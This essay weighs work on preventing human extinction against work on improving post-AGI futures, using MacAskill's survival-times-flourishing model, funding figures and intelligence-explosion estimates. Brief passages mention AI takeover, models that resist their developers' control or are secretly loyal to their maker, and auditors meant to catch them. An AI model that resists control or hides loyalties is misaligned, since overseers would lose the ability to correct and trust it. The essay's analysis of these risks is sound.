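The public figures fit MacAskill's guess of 10 to 100 times for power concentration, but don't narrow that range much. They are weaker evidence about Flourishing as a whole, which includes far more than power concentration.

Extinction prevention also has neglected areas. In a review of 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens reports a rough estimate that efforts to get governments and companies to adopt safety measures receive less than a tenth as much as safety research. He also cites an estimate that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. A newcomer who wants to avoid crowded work could therefore draft safety legislation instead of moving to post-AGI work.

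Small fields don't always have room for newcomers. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill says that many post-AGI problems have almost no trained people available to work on them, but he warns that few organisations could employ such people. By contrast, some companies might pay a starting technical safety researcher about a million dollars a year, including shares. MacAskill wants about 15% of effective altruists to work outside the movement's established causes for now, rising to 30% or more as the newer fields grow. 80,000 Hours is more cautious about power concentration. It advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because careless work could give ideas to people who want power.

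### People will pay to stay alive

MacAskill expects extinction prevention to become less neglected because most people do not want to die. As they learn how large the risks are, they will probably put more money and political effort into reducing them. He calls this wish to survive *latent demand* because it exists before anyone acts on it.

Economists measure a similar wish with the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million, roughly the figure the United States government uses.

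Now suppose a programme would reduce the chance that everyone in the United States dies by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. With a population of about 340 million:

willingness to pay per person = $10,000,000 × 0.001 = $10,000

willingness to pay in total = $10,000 × 340,000,000 = $3.4 trillion

MacAskill states the result cautiously as over $1 trillion. All the funders on Manifund's list together are expected to give only about 1/1,800 of $3.4 trillion to AI safety in 2026. The calculation ignores future generations, so a voter who cared only about people alive today would have reason to support much more spending.

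However, $3.4 trillion is more than a tenth of what the United States produces in a year. The $10 million figure comes from choices about much smaller risks, such as whether to take a slightly more dangerous job for higher pay. A family of four would owe $40,000, which many families do not have. Each family would be just as safe if its neighbours paid and it did not, so the money would have to come through taxes. MacAskill does not expect governments to spend such amounts, but he thinks some of the demand will turn into action as the danger becomes more obvious.

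The record on pandemics gives some reason to doubt even this. COVID-19 probably killed more than 20 million people and did more than $10 trillion of economic damage. Yet 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether the world is any better prepared for the next pandemic, and estimates that total spending to prevent the worst ones is probably under $10 billion. People wanted to stay alive and had just had a very strong warning, but most of their demand for protection did not lead to action.

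The calculation also fits pandemics better than AI takeover, because the value of a statistical life measures what people would pay to avoid death, not loss of control. MacAskill thinks humanity has perhaps an 80% or greater chance of surviving a takeover. Suppose, more optimistically than he does, that 80% of takeovers would kill nobody and the rest would kill everyone. A programme that cut the risk of takeover by 0.1 percentage points would then cut the risk of death by only 0.02 points, and Americans would pay about $680 billion for that reduction. They would probably also pay something to keep control, which this figure leaves out.

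No comparable group of people is willing to pay for distant resources to be used well. If a government wastes a galaxy ten thousand years from now, nobody alive today will be poorer or die sooner. MacAskill therefore expects the use of resources outside the solar system to stay neglected even if signs appear that the issue is pressing. He expects the same of efforts to make the future somewhat better if a misaligned AI does kill everyone. Digital minds have no votes or money of their own, and he warns that self-interest may lead people to oppose giving them rights.

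This argument applies to only some post-AGI work. MacAskill acknowledges that there is a lot of demand to avoid authoritarian rule. Many people may work on preventing concentration of power once the public sees it coming, while digital minds and distant resources still get almost no attention.

Strong latent demand can also be a reason to work on preventing extinction, as MacAskill concedes. If people already want to survive and lack only information about the danger, an advocate may need only to inform them, whereas an advocate for digital minds would first have to persuade people to care. If the first advocate's work led the United States to spend one ten-thousandth of the $3.4 trillion, that would be $340 million, more than half the total of all the grants Manifund lists for 2025. So the same demand that is likely to make extinction prevention crowded may also make early work on it unusually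 effective.

### Did people start paying in 2026?

AI risk became a much more prominent public issue in 2026, so some of this demand should have begun to appear. The growth in grants is weaker evidence than it first appears, because much of the money comes from a few rich people who were already worried. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are Coefficient's main funders. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another long-standing donor, provided all the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round.

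New donors are better evidence. Manifund reports that in September the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. In October the chip company Nvidia promised $250 million worth of computing power over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. By Manifund's count, the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but it may give about $250 million in 2026.

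Not all of this money is for preventing extinction. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people as well as biological threats and the safety of AI models. Beckers's fund supports work on loss of control, but also on power concentration and AI's gradual effects on human development, so some of the new money may go to post-AGI work.

New state laws show a similar mixture. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest AI developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The incidents it lists include an AI system evading its developer's control. Lawmakers who vote for this may be thinking of a chemical attack or a power cut, and few need to believe that AI could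 cause extinction. Dickens thinks rules like these are easy to support but too weak to prevent extinction. They also don't protect digital minds or determine who may own other star systems.

In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls and an external auditor. A good auditor could catch a model that resists control or one that is secretly loyal to its maker, so the accord might help prevent both AI takeover and coups. But companies can easily promise this if nobody can enforce it. The open letter that AI company staff published in July is also limited evidence of what the public wants, since its signers already worked in the industry.

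These events fit MacAskill's prediction that people will demand protection from AI as they notice its dangers. They are much weaker evidence that people will act to prevent extinction in particular, because most of the measures would make sense to someone who feared only cyberattacks and industrial accidents.

### Jobs and democracy are already busy fields

A critic of the neglectedness claim can point out that a huge amount of effort already goes into making societies fairer and freer. The United States alone spends about $1.7 trillion a year on welfare. Economists were studying how machines affect wages long before language models existed, and courts and journalists work to restrain governments in every democracy. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that much of what governments, lawyers, academics and civil society already do helps prevent moderate concentrations of power.

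MacAskill answers that a busy field can contain an important question that hardly anyone studies. Many people fight autocracy, for example, but very few work on how to prevent a military coup carried out with AI.

| Broad topic | Who already works on it | A narrower question about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and income | Economists, labour ministries, trade unions | How would a state support its people if their work brought in almost no tax? |
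| Democracy | Courts, election monitors, political scientists | Who could stop an order to an army of AI systems? |
| Public debate | Journalists, fact-checkers, schools | How could voters detect an AI adviser that slightly favours its maker? |
| Outer space | Space agencies, specialist lawyers | Who may claim resources outside the solar system? |
| Animal welfare | Charities, food companies, regulators | Will AI systems give any weight to animals' interests? |

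The evidence of neglect in the last column is uneven. It is fairly good for AI armies, where the count is a few dozen people. Dickens estimates that animals get under 5% of AI safety resources. The evidence is weak for jobs, since economists have already begun to study how to tax an economy that pays few wages, and the OpenAI Foundation is developing a separate programme on the economic effects of AI. An altruist who wants to study unemployment after AGI would be joining a large profession, so she should have a specific reason to think it has overlooked her question.

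The existing fields could also take up the narrower questions quickly. A constitutional lawyer already knows how courts respond to illegal orders, and may need only a few months to learn what changes when the soldiers are machines. If a thousand such lawyers turned to the subject next year, specialists would no longer be scarce, though there are only a few dozen now. The current number of specialists is therefore a poor guide to how neglected a problem will be when the work matters.

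### Will others deal with these problems in time?

Some people argue that altruists can leave post-AGI problems alone because, if a problem is real, the people it threatens will notice and deal with it. Climate change partly supports this view. Governments signed the first global climate treaty in 1992, and worldwide climate finance is now about $1.6 trillion a year, according to 80,000 Hours.

Climate spending took more than thirty years after the treaty to reach that level, and the world had already warmed considerably by then. Societies may have only a few years between the first clear signs of AGI and irreversible decisions. If so, a response as slow as the one to climate change would come too late, however large it became.

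Noticing a problem may not be enough to solve it either, since competition with rivals could keep governments automating even after they saw the harm. People plotting a power grab could also interfere with the warning. 80,000 Hours points out that they would have reason to hide what their AI systems can do and to use AI to lobby individual politicians. But most powerful people stand to lose if a small group takes everything, so presidents, generals and company directors would have strong reasons to resist. The objection is therefore fairly persuasive for a coup that develops slowly and in public, but much less so for one that depends on a secret loyalty.

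The objection applies at least as strongly to extinction prevention. Everyone who wants to live has a reason to help prevent extinction, so an altruist who trusts others to deal with real problems should trust them to deal with extinction too. People who would speak for digital minds or for the use of distant galaxies are the most likely to act too late, or not at all.

An altruist might still avoid these problems because she sees nothing useful to do. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* says that problem could be very important but that it is unclear what anyone could do about it. Dickens left digital minds and AI-enabled coups out of his main recommendations partly because he saw no way to solve them before transformative AI arrives. A lack of work on a problem may mean that people have overlooked it or that they have considered it and found nothing promising to do.

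## How much is at stake if humanity survives?

A neglected problem is worth a newcomer's time only if solving it would do a lot of good. MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which people survive could do far more good than making survival certain. His argument relies on a model with only two numbers, Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F), and the result changes enormously with the values chosen for them.

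### From expected value to S × F

In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) approximate the expected value of the future by multiplying S by F. They define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Total extinction scores 0, and a *best feasible future*, which is better than 99.99% of the ways things could go, scores 1.

They begin by splitting the value of an action at the year 2100:

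expected value = value before 2100 + value after 2100

They assume, as longtermists do, that nearly all value lies in the far future, so they drop the first part. The second part depends on whether humanity survives the century:

value after 2100 = (chance of surviving × value if it survives) + (chance of not surviving × value if it does not)

"Not surviving" covers any event that all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value, so the second bracket is close to zero. That leaves:

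expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future, and F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one.

Civilisation could still end after 2100, but MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing done today can affect that later risk. A 50% chance of a fatal disaster soon after 2100 would then halve the value of both kinds of work, leaving their relative value unchanged. JackM, a commenter on the EA Forum, objected that altruists should want lasting safety, which is much harder to achieve than one safe century. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, replied that the ways to reduce later risks, such as making human decisions wiser, look more like work on F than work on S.

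The model also assumes that F is positive. JackM pointed out that survival could be bad, for instance if people create huge numbers of digital minds that suffer. When F is low, it doesn't take much to make it negative. Suppose nine surviving futures in ten are worth 0.1, and the tenth is as bad as the best feasible future is good:

F = (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × −1) = −0.01

With these numbers, preventing extinction would do slight harm on average. MacAskill gives suffering about four to ten times as much weight as happiness, but he expects people to create terrible things much less often than they miss chances to create good ones. Ben West, another commenter, replied to JackM that projects that reliably improve the future are hard to find, and that preventing extinction often seems one of the safest bets.

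### How the ratio depends on S and F

MacAskill illustrates the model with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which are close to his own estimates. The future then has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing all risk to survival would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 72% of that value, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 0.10 to just 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10.

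For any values of S and F:

ratio = (gain from perfecting the future) ÷ (gain from making survival certain) = S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S)

The ratio is 1 when S and F are equal. If F is lower than S, there is more to gain from improving the future, and if S is lower, there is more to gain from survival.

| S | F | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
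| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell consider a range from 1.9 to 9,801 reasonable and settle on about 100. The supplement's table mostly gives the gains from solving 1% of each problem, but its last row gives the gains from solving each problem completely, which doesn't change the ratio.

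MacAskill concedes that the argument fails for anyone who thinks doom very likely. If F is 0.1, survival becomes the larger problem only when the chance of surviving falls below 10%. Seth Herd, a commenter who works on alignment, thinks nobody can defend a risk of disaster below 10%, but even if the risk were 50%, perfecting the future would gain nine times as much as eliminating the risk. Someone who thinks survival has more at stake is therefore more likely to disagree with MacAskill about F than about S.

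The ratio of 36 compares solving equal shares of two problems of different sizes, so it does not mean that one person would do 36 times as much good. Solving 1% of the survival problem raises S by 0.2 percentage points, while solving 1% of the other problem raises F by 0.9 points. If a newcomer could raise either number by one percentage point, the gain from raising F would be only eight times as large (0.008 against 0.001). Which comparison is more useful depends on how hard it is to raise each number, and MacAskill thinks F is harder to raise.

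Because the model multiplies S by F, raising either number makes raising the other more valuable. If F rose from 0.1 to 0.2, each point of S would be worth twice as much. So an altruist who expects others to succeed at post-AGI work has more reason to work on survival.

Other intelligent life could also change both numbers. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that, if humans alone died out, another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation. A plague that killed every human might therefore destroy less than half of the expected value, and S would be higher than an estimate based only on the risk of human extinction. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. That lowers F, because some of what a mediocre human civilisation achieved would have happened without it. Neither possibility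 makes it much less bad if an AI kills everyone and then spreads through space, since the AI could displace the aliens too.

### A wonderful future could miss most of the value

People could be happy even if F is low. In the essay series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live as they like, without war or needless suffering, on an Earth where nature has recovered. They argue that even this might achieve only a small part of what is possible.

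MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of a future by comparing it to a gamble. A future is worth 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who gives a utopia a value of 0.1 must therefore think it would be better to have an 11% chance of the best feasible future and an 89% chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such judgements are not intuitively obvious. They add that even if a gamble is better on average, it doesn't follow that anyone has the right to take it with other people's lives.

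They accept such judgements because a single mistake could lose most of the value without the people living with it noticing. The utopia might stay in one solar system when it could have filled galaxies. Its people might design new minds for constant bliss when knowledge and friendship also matter, or pursue achievement when only happiness counts. They might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs.

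A simple model shows how such mistakes compound. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them scores 0.48. The average future is therefore worth between 6% and 7% as much as the 99.9th-percentile one, which is close to MacAskill's estimate of F.

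The match is less impressive than it looks, because the number of factors is arbitrary. With two factors, the average future would achieve about 26% of the value of a very lucky one, and with ten, about 2%. The factors may not be independent either, since a society wise enough to get happiness right might also get freedom right. If all five factors always rose and fell together, the average future would achieve about 17%. Multiplying the factors is also only one way to combine them. If people could make up for a lack of diversity with more happiness, a single flaw would reduce the future's value much less.

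### The answer depends on a theory of value

How narrow the target is depends partly on whether twice as many resources, used equally well, can do twice as much good, as they can on a *linear* theory. MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 20 billion galaxies that people could affect, so on this theory a perfect civilisation that never left the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value. A common-sense utopia around a single star would achieve almost none of it. To get close to the best feasible value, people would have to spread much further and also put most of the resources to nearly their best use. If the best use of a galaxy is a hundred times as good as an ordinary one, a universe full of ordinary happy societies would achieve only 1% of that value.

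On a *bounded* theory, value approaches a ceiling, so adding more good things eventually makes little difference. This seems to favour the utopia, which might already be near the ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most bounded theories are nevertheless hard to satisfy:

- If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may be infinite, humanity's contribution is a tiny step along a very long curve. A tiny piece of a curve is almost straight, so the theory becomes linear in practice.
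- If it applies only to humanity's contribution, and the theory scores good and bad things separately, a little suffering can spoil a huge civilisation. One star system of misery among 10²² good ones could cost more than half the value.
- If the theory subtracts the bad from the good before it applies the ceiling, a wide range of futures is nearly as good as the best.

They reject the last theory partly because of an odd case. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled out several million galaxies of happiness, adding one utopia around one star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

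This is a real problem, but many people will find it worse that the linear theory ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A reader who can't accept that ranking has some reason to prefer the theory MacAskill and Moorhouse reject, which implies a much higher F.

Someone unsure which theory is right could average them. In one of their examples, a person gives equal credence to a linear theory, on which the utopia is worth 0.0001, and to two bounded theories, on which it is worth 0.8:

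average value of the utopia = (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.533

If every surviving future were like this, F would be 0.533, and with S at 0.8 the ratio would fall from 36 to 3.5.

However, this average assumes that the same amount is at stake between extinction and the best feasible future under all three theories. MacAskill and Moorhouse think more is at stake under the linear theory, so it should count for more. They point out that around the 1920s astronomers learned that the part of the universe people could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone averaging this way would then have had to cut the linear theory's weight by a factor of more than a billion in choices about events of a fixed size, which seems absurd. But if the theory under which the most is at stake always counts for most, it can dominate a decision even when a person finds it implausible.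 MacAskill and Moorhouse call such comparisons "very thorny" and draw no strong conclusions from them.

Linear theories also have political consequences. In a reply on the EA Forum, MacAskill noted that they weaken one of the usual arguments against autocracy, at least outside the solar system. That argument rests on the reasonable fear that a single ruler could be terrible. On a linear theory, some real chance of a near-best outcome is better than a guarantee of an acceptable one, and a single decision-maker might get every factor right at once. MacAskill feels torn about this but leans towards spreading power widely. An altruist could therefore accept a low F and still disagree with most post-AGI advocates about which future to aim for.

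### Will people aim for the best future?

Engineers often hit narrow targets. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. F could therefore be high, even on a demanding theory of value, if most powerful people worked out what was best and wanted to bring it about, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that they will.

People today agree on a lot, including the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these things help with almost any goal. A person who cares only about pleasure and one who cares only about achievement both want medicine that works. If technology let each of them redesign their own mind, one might choose constant bliss and the other a life of difficult projects, and each might think the other had wasted everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people to walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions.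 They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

Superintelligent AI could correct people's factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but Bentham's Bulldog warned that people might not act on its moral advice. They might not even ask for it. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook, and someone with a superintelligent adviser might likewise ask it only how to get more of what she already wants.

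Wealth also won't necessarily make people generous. Very rich people soon run out of useful things to buy for themselves, so we might expect them to spend the rest on others. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they would earn $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence of selfishness, because billionaires reinvest most of their income, and giving may be 20–50% of what they spend. We also can't tell much from these figures about whether the money goes to the best causes.

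MacAskill and Moorhouse make a more general argument from the nature of morality. If objective moral facts exist, most people may find them so strange that they refuse to act on them. If no such facts exist, nothing draws people with different starting points towards the same view. The second claim is persuasive. The first is more speculative, since nobody knows how strange the truth would be or how people would respond after long reflection.

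The future could still go very well even if only some people aimed for the best, because they could trade with everyone else. Suppose a tenth of people want to fill distant galaxies with happy digital minds, while the rest care mostly about life near Earth. The majority could give up its claims to those galaxies in return for more resources close to home. If the minority were right about what matters, the future would be nearly as good as possible, even though most people never agreed with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade is the most likely route to a mostly great future, but only under the right conditions, which would not exist if, for example, a dictator owned everything and had no need to trade.

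In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put F below 1%. He raised it to close to 10% after considering the arguments about agreement and trade, then lowered it to 5–10% after further work. With S at 0.8, an F of 1% gives a ratio of 396, 5% gives 76 and 10% gives 36. His estimate of how much is at stake changed about tenfold without any new evidence about AI or extinction, which is a reason for newcomers not to give any one figure much weight.

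### Views that give more weight to survival

A person who thinks that freedom and abundance are nearly all that matters may put F at 0.9. If S is 0.8, making survival certain would gain 0.18 and perfecting the future only 0.08. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this view "easygoing liberalism". One commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* defended a similar view, arguing that future people should judge their own world, that they will be much wiser than anyone alive now, and that their ancestors will have had a long time to steer towards a world they like.

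This reply has some force against anyone who wants to impose today's ideals on the future. But future people could engineer themselves or their children to be content with very little, and contented people would not notice the absence of minds they could have created.

Another reason to put survival first is that the people at risk are alive now. The model leaves them out because it ignores value before 2100, and MacAskill accepts that special obligations to them generally favour work on survival. Suppose someone values their lives half as much as the difference between extinction and the best feasible future. With S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, making survival certain would gain 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.12, and the ratio would fall from 36 to 6. The two gains would be equal if this person valued the lives of people alive now 3.5 times as much as that difference.

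A longtermist would find that weight absurd, but a mother thinking of her children may not. But her reason applies only to disasters that kill people, so it gives her less cause to prevent a takeover that leaves everyone alive. She would also have a reason to prevent a dictatorship that her children would live under, and preventing it would count as work on F in the model.

Some critics reject scoring futures at all. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* applies to longtermism the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. If moral knowledge also grows, any present estimate of F compares unknown futures with an unknown ideal. This is a good reason to distrust the exact ratios but a weaker one to ignore F, since MacAskill agrees that people have almost no idea what the best futures look like. He recommends aiming for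 what he calls *viatopia*, a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can thrive and society can still change course. Popper's argument supports keeping options open in this way.

### Which worlds get saved?

So far, S and F have been treated as independent, but the societies most likely to destroy themselves may also be the ones that would have used the future poorly. Trammell made this argument in 2018, and MacAskill and Trammell illustrate it with two equally likely worlds.

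| | Well-run world | Badly run world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 2% | 38% | 20% |

Now suppose an altruist learns that a catastrophe would have happened without her work. Such a catastrophe was much more likely in the badly run world, so she probably lives there. By Bayes' rule:

chance of the badly run world = (0.5 × 0.38) ÷ (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.19 ÷ 0.20 = 95%

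expected F = (0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 19%) = 1.9%

The future she saved was worth 1.9% of the best feasible one on average, not the 10% she had assumed. Raising S is therefore only about a fifth as valuable as it seemed. If altruists removed all risk in both worlds, they would gain 0.38% of the best feasible value instead of 2%, and the ratio of 36 would become about 185. MacAskill and Trammell see no strong reason for a matching discount on work that raises F. They also think a world that has just escaped one catastrophe is more likely than average to face another.

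The result depends entirely on the invented link between high risk and low value, and MacAskill and Trammell give an example of how the link could run the other way. Nobody knows how much intelligence a given amount of computing power could produce with the best possible software. If it is a lot, AI might become dangerous more suddenly, raising the risk of takeover, but a good civilisation could also create more value with the same computers. Suppose the world with a 38% risk has an F of 19%, and the world with a 2% risk has an F of 1%. The same calculation gives an expected F of 18.1% after a successful rescue, so raising S would be nearly twice as valuable as it first appeared. MacAskill and Trammell think the link between high risk and low value is probably stronger, but call this debatable.

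Larks, a commenter on the EA Forum, thought competition was a more important counterexample. Rivalry between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous, but it has also produced much of humanity's scientific and economic progress. A world under a single ruler might be safer but worse. MacAskill accepted much of this history but doubted it would repeat itself. Liberal societies did well partly because they were good at making discoveries, and after AGI every society may be able to make them.

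Ben West doubted there was much of a link in either direction. His estimate of the risk depends largely on how hard alignment is and how quickly AI could improve itself, and neither is much evidence of whether people would use the future well. If he is right, expected F stays at about 10% after a rescue. MacAskill replied that, besides learning that the risk was high, the altruist has learned that the problem was solvable and that nobody else would have solved it in time, which suggests that the world is badly run.

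This reply is convincing when the missing work was something any competent government would have done, such as making companies test their models, but less so when the altruist made a technical discovery that well-run societies could easily have missed. It also matters whether her work has a lasting effect on safety. Another commenter argued that a world could make itself permanently safe only with a lot of cooperation, so the worlds that manage it should have a higher F than average. The same commenter admitted that a regime of mass surveillance might also achieve permanent safety.

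## How long is the window, and can the work wait?

Working toward a better future is worth a lot only if someone can still bring it about. The *window* is the time between AGI becoming common and an irreversible outcome, such as extinction or lock-in. Some people expect the window to be so short that a post-AGI society is hardly worth planning for. Others think the planning can wait because later AI will do it better.

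### The case for a short window

The argument from a short window runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence arrives soon after AGI becomes common.
2. It quickly brings either extinction or a permanent settlement of who controls the future.
3. People will therefore have little time to steer a post-AGI society.
4. So altruists should work on survival first.

Cotra (2021), *AMA*, contains an early exchange about this. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was answering questions from EA Forum users. Michael Aird asked her whether, if transformative AI arrived in 2050 and the transition were more or less over by 2060, better institutions built today could still do predictable good after 2060, other than by making the transition itself go better. He suspected that some effective altruists assumed the institutions could not, because the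 upheaval would erase their other effects.

Cotra said she had not thought deeply about it. She found technology that could lock in values the most compelling reason to expect an effect to last more than several hundred years. Her example was a space probe with instructions for creating a particular kind of digital life and error correction to keep the instructions from drifting. She thought many people acted as if they couldn't affect anything after transformative AI because they expected such technology to arrive very soon after it. Aird largely agreed, but he worried that others had turned a substantial chance of this into a near certainty without noticing they were making an assumption. He later thought the assumption was at least 50% likely to be roughly true, but not 99% likely to be almost entirely true.

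Aird's counterexample was the Industrial Revolution. Many countries, religions and political systems that existed before it were still there long after it. He thought some people who pushed for democracy or against slavery beforehand could have predicted that their work would still do good afterwards. They might have done even more good if they had known where industry would take off and concentrated on the countries that were about to become powerful.

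The comparison partly holds. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 made taxes depend on Parliament's consent, and the steam engine did not change that. But the organised British campaign against the slave trade began only in the 1780s, when cotton mills were already running, and those mills increased the demand for cotton that enslaved people grew in America. Reformers could also see what was changing and respond because the Industrial Revolution took several generations, whereas a two-year transition would be too short for that.

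A more recent post, *the future will be weirder than that*, argues more strongly for a sharp break. Its author sees no obvious way for the politics of 2026 to have any force after AGI, even if people solve alignment. Someone had argued that farm lobbies would keep defending bans on cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, after AGI. The author replies that nobody has yet described a post-AGI world in which current law still applies. However, a law stays in force until somebody repeals it, breaks it or overthrows the state that made it, so anyone who expects AGI to end the bans also has to explain how. The post asks for more proposals about superintelligence and fewer about the probably short period before AGI, but it doesn't say that survival comes first.

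### What a short window would change

Whether a short window favours work on survival depends on how the window ends. If everyone dies, a fairer tax system does good only until then. If the window ends in lock-in, the taxes and laws in force at the time may last for a very long time.

For example, say there is a 20% chance that the window ends in extinction and an 80% chance that it ends in lock-in with people alive and in control. (A takeover that left people alive would be another kind of lock-in, which this example ignores.) A new law makes each year after AGI one unit better, and lock-in would preserve it for 10,000 years:

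expected good with a 2-year window = 2 + (0.8 × 10,000) = 8,002

expected good with a 20-year window = 20 + (0.8 × 10,000) = 8,020

If extinction were certain, the law would do 2 units of good in the short window and 20 in the long one. But if there is a real chance of lock-in, the length of the window hardly affects the law's value, and the risk of extinction reduces that value by only a fifth. So anyone who ignores post-AGI work because the window is short must also believe that extinction is nearly certain, that no law will survive the transition, or that whatever gets locked in will be good anyway.

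The length of the window matters much more for when to do the work. Suppose AGI will become common in four years, and a group has a 5% chance of getting its law passed in each year that it tries. The law is worth 100 units if it is in force when lock-in arrives and people have survived:

value of the group's work = 100 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.95^(years of work))

| | 2-year window | 20-year window |
|---|---|---|
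| Years of work if the group starts now | 6 | 24 |
| Years of work if it waits for AGI | 2 | 20 |
| Value of starting now | 21.2 | 56.6 |
| Value of waiting | 7.8 | 51.3 |
| Gain from starting early | 13.4 | 5.3 |

The group is less likely to succeed if the window is short, but it gains about two and a half times as much from starting early as it would with a long window. This is because, with a long window, it would probably have passed the law later anyway.

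Research on preventing a takeover also has to be ready before the window closes, so a short window makes early safety research more valuable too. A short window is a reason to hurry with both kinds of work, and by itself it does not favour either.

Depending on the order of events, altruists could focus on preventing extinction first. If the danger came in the first year and nothing became permanent until the twentieth, the survivors would still have nineteen years to write laws. Most post-AGI work can also wait if societies can still change their institutions a century after superintelligence arrives.

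### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the most detailed numerical argument for rapid change, comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the number of AI systems companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year. Each year, running a model took about a tenth as much computing power as the year before, and companies had about 2.5 times as much computing power to run models on. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little research. Once AI does as much research as all human scientists, total effort would grow at close to AI's rate.

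Doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as many discoveries, because some researchers duplicate one another's work and each discovery tends to make the next one harder to find. After allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years, nearly doubling every year, to produce a century of progress. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own development. Even so, the research effort supplied by AI grows ten million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

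Physical experiments are the main reason for doubt. Imagine that 10% of the time a discovery takes goes on trials that nobody can hurry, and that AI makes everything else a thousand times faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 9.9

Even this would fall just short of a century's progress in a decade. If the trials took 20% of the time, discovery could become at most five times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI would design better experiments and replace some with simulations, and that scientists could run more in parallel. They add that mathematics and computer science need few experiments. To be cautious, they assume that research effort would have to grow ten times more than their simple model requires. But the factor of ten is a guess, and the extra effort helps only if more thinking can make up for missing experiments.

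If a century of technological progress happened in a decade, the length of the window would depend on how much of that progress permanent control requires, which nobody knows, so it would not necessarily be two years. The window would last three years if control requires technology that people would otherwise have taken thirty years to invent, and ten years if it requires a century's worth.

People would also have less time to deal with each new development in those years, because their own thinking would not speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Institutional delays would matter more too. The American drug regulator held a key meeting on a COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial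 results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology moved ten times as fast, a month's delay would matter as much as a ten-month delay does now.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes four routes from human-level AGI to superintelligence: adding computing power, finding a new kind of AI, organising many AGI systems into collectives, and using AI to improve AI. Developers could follow several routes at once, so an obstacle on one would not necessarily lengthen the window.

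The gap between common AGI and superintelligence might be very short. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of AGI systems, running enormously faster because of more computing power and more efficient use of it, would amount to superintelligence, even if no single copy were cleverer than a person. If so, superintelligence might require only more and faster copies of AGI, with no further breakthrough. But a million competent clerks can't necessarily do what one great physicist can, and copies working for rival firms would not all pursue the same plan.

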